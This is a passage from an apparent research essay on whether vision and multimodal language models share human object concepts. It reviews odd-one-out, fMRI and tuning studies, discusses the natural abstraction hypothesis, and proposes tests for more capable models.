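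The last reply is that human data can make representations more humanlike again, as they did in AligNet. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), Lampinen and Greff report that alignment moved the networks' representations of two dogs of the same breed closer together and those of an owl and a truck further apart, roughly in line with how people rank such categories. Before alignment, most of the networks picked a cat as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, because of superficial features such as background colour.

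This is good news for anyone who wants humanlike vision models, but it also supports much of the pessimists' case, because the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to explain why the human arrangement would appear without such help. The method also depends on judgments that ordinary people can make in seconds and mostly agree on. People could not supply millions of reliable judgments about concepts they find difficult or features that only the model has detected.

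### Multimodal language models and human object concepts

The systems that matter most for this argument are now language models rather than ImageNet classifiers. Many are multimodal, meaning they take in pictures as well as text. Because they answer questions, researchers can give them the odd-one-out test in the same form they give it to people.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given pictures. They then used a method that other researchers had used on people to find 66 properties that best explained each system's choices. Each object gets a score of zero or higher on every property.

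The properties were mostly easy to name, and people and both models shared many of the main ones, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. To test how well each set of properties captured ordinary categories, the team used each set to sort 1,112 objects into 18 groups. Accuracy was 87.1 percent with the human properties, 83.4 percent with GPT-3.5's and 78.3 percent with Gemini's, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

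The differences were also systematic. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with extra properties for vegetables, headwear and livestock, but they had fewer properties for how things look. Only people had separate properties for white, red and black, or for tubular and rounded shapes.

Language models that never see pictures have a similar gap. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. The models failed to match people on features tied to the senses and to movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that similarities taken from language models predict people's odd-one-out choices, though not up to the limit set by human disagreement, and diverge from people's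 judgments on visual properties. Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt view would predict this gap in text-only models, but it is more surprising in Gemini, which had the pictures.

#### Answers and internal distances

Du and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring which objects a model treats as similar. One used its answers to the odd-one-out questions, and the other used the distances between its internal activity patterns. For Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model whose internal activity they could inspect, the similarities based on answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those based on internal distances at only 0.42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two figures were close, at 0.51 and 0.49.

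The concept shapes Qwen2-VL's decisions more than it shapes the similarities between the model's internal representations, the opposite of what the cow example might lead one to fear. This is probably because a question directs the model to the features relevant to the answer, while the distances between its internal representations also reflect everything else it has encoded about a picture. Studies that compare only these distances may therefore underestimate how humanlike such a model's choices are.

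How researchers ask for the answer also makes a large difference. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 453,642 triplets. They asked each model to answer at once or to reason step by step first. They then tuned the models on human choices, each paired with a written reason based on the property that had most influenced people. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which model and person agreed. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and disagreement among people limits the score to 68.7 percent.

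| Qwen3-VL | Immediate answer | With reasoning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

These results are weak evidence for either pessimism or optimism about more capable systems. Agreement falls with size in the first column, but the largest model does best in the second. There are only three models, and the largest uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is not simply a bigger version of the others. Its immediate answers are so close to guessing that it may have had trouble with the format of the question. Reasoning closes most of the gap, which suggests that the models had the relevant concepts but did not use them when choosing quickly.

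A comparison across generations is less encouraging, because newer models are evidently not always more humanlike. With reasoning, the older Qwen2.5-VL, at 7 billion parameters, agreed with people on 56.6 percent of triplets, over four percentage points more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. E and colleagues tested the older model on only a sixth of the triplets, but that was still about 75,600, too many for chance to explain the gap.

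A model given the right concept may still not use it well. When the team told the smallest Qwen3-VL which property had mattered most to people and had it reason from there, its agreement with people fell from 53.4 to 49.0 percent. Only tuning reliably improved agreement, and the tuned models still got only two thirds of the way from guessing to the limit. The best vision networks in Muttenthaler and colleagues' studies, fitted to the same kind of choices, came somewhat closer to that limit.

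Tuning had mixed effects on general ability. Scores on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, rose by 3 to 4 points in all three models, while scores on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, fell by up to 3.6 points. About three quarters of the tuning data was ordinary image tasks, so the gains on MMMU may not have come from the human choices.

#### Comparisons with the brain

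Language models can predict activity in the human visual system surprisingly well. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset of eight people viewing photographs. They gave a language model only the photographs' captions. A regression from the model's activity then predicted responses in higher visual areas almost as well as other participants' responses did.

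The captions name the objects in a photograph, so those names alone might have produced the match. To check this, the team gave the language model only the object category names or only the nouns from each caption. Both matched the higher visual areas less well than full captions did. Scrambling the words of a caption hardly changed the model's activity, so grammar did not explain the difference. The match was better with all the words, which together describe the whole scene.

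Doerig and colleagues then trained vision networks to turn a photograph into the language model's representation of its caption. These networks matched the brain better than many leading vision models trained on far more data. This supports the reply that the training objective matters more than accuracy. It is weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because the captions already expressed human concepts.

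Adding vision to a language model does not always make it more brain-like. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compared pairs of related models, one trained only on text and the other trained further on pictures. The multimodal models better predicted when readers' eyes would jump back to earlier words, but they matched the readers' fMRI recordings no better than the text-only models.

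Multimodal models can also share a concept with people while lacking simpler skills that people build on. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the researcher Storrs describes models that have difficulty separating two overlapping shapes. Some people with impaired vision have similar difficulties, but the models' overall pattern of failures is extremely rare in humans. Storrs suggests that captions often name objects but seldom describe the exact length or position of a line. If so, such a model may give the same answers as people about bears and chairs but reach them differently.

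None of these studies tests whether the trend among ImageNet networks carries over to general systems. Doing so would require measuring how humanlike many models are across a wide range of capability, including models that surpass people at the task. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are long outdated, and the Qwen models are small. The multimodal models tested so far have many human object concepts but use them imperfectly, and there is no clear sign that the strongest models use them least.

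### When likeness to people helps a system learn

Both gLocal and AligNet improved learning from a few examples, which suggests that humanlike concepts might make a system more capable. If so, developers would have a reason to preserve them even without caring about alignment. But according to the review *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that learning from few examples was best in models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different, and worst in those in between.

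It is easy to see why similarity helps. A person who labels two pictures "bird" expects the learner to extend the label to whatever people find similar. A simple case shows how strong dissimilarity could help too. Suppose a person and a network each judge which of two pictures is more like a third, that each picks either picture equally often, and that they agree with probability p. The information that one answer carries about the other, in bits, is

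information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a person and a network always agree on a two-way choice with equally common answers, the person's answer provides 1 bit of information about the network's. If they agree 90 percent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and at 50 percent it provides none. At 10 percent it provides 0.53 bits again, because a network that nearly always disagrees can be interpreted by reversing its answers. Real networks don't simply reverse human judgments, but the example shows that systematic disagreement can be as informative as agreement.

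The U complicates the natural abstraction argument. If it also holds for much stronger systems, a system with concepts very unlike ours would learn quickly from a few human examples, as would a system that shares our concepts. Quick learning would then be an unreliable sign of shared concepts, though it is a natural one to use and developers will look for it anyway. Selecting for it would move them away from the middle of the U but would not determine which end they reached. They should still be able to see the early part of a drift away from human concepts, because learning from human examples would get worse before it got better.

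### What to look for in stronger models

The most direct test would follow one family of models, trained identically at several sizes, on a task where the largest clearly outperform people. Researchers would measure likeness to humans without tuning, and separately for each of the three meanings. If all three kept rising or levelled off after the models surpassed people, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the models' decisions came to depend on features people don't use while human concepts remained readable, that would be consistent with step 4 of Wentworth's argument but cast doubt on step 5. On the severe version of the pessimistic reading, even the readable concepts would fade.

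Researchers could also measure how much human data it takes to find a concept in each model. They would fit a readout for "tool" or "dangerous" and record how many human judgments it needs to reach a given accuracy on new objects. If the number falls in stronger models, the concept is taking a simpler form inside them, as Wentworth expects, and if it rises, the concept is becoming harder to locate. Larger models have more units to fit, which by itself can raise the number, so researchers should first compress every model's representations to the same number of dimensions.

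Reading a concept out of a model doesn't show whether the model uses it, so researchers also need pictures in which the human feature and a merely convenient one point to different labels, such as a cow on a beach. These pictures have to be new, since a model may have learned the well-known examples. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks implies that stronger and more broadly trained models should increasingly rely on the human feature. If they rely on the convenient one whenever it predicts the label better, greater capability is not correcting the problem.

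People may be able to learn some features that they don't currently use. When a model beats people at a task, researchers could isolate the feature responsible and try to teach it to people from examples, much as a radiologist learns to notice a sign that a beginner overlooks. If people learned the feature, the model would have extended human concepts. Features would be alien in Olah's sense if instruments could measure them clearly but repeated attempts to teach people to recognise them failed.

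None of these tests can rule out that a match comes from human choices in the training data. A model trained on uncaptioned video from cameras that nobody aimed would largely avoid this problem. If it grouped objects as people do without using any human judgments, that would be better evidence for natural abstractions than any result from the multimodal models tested so far.
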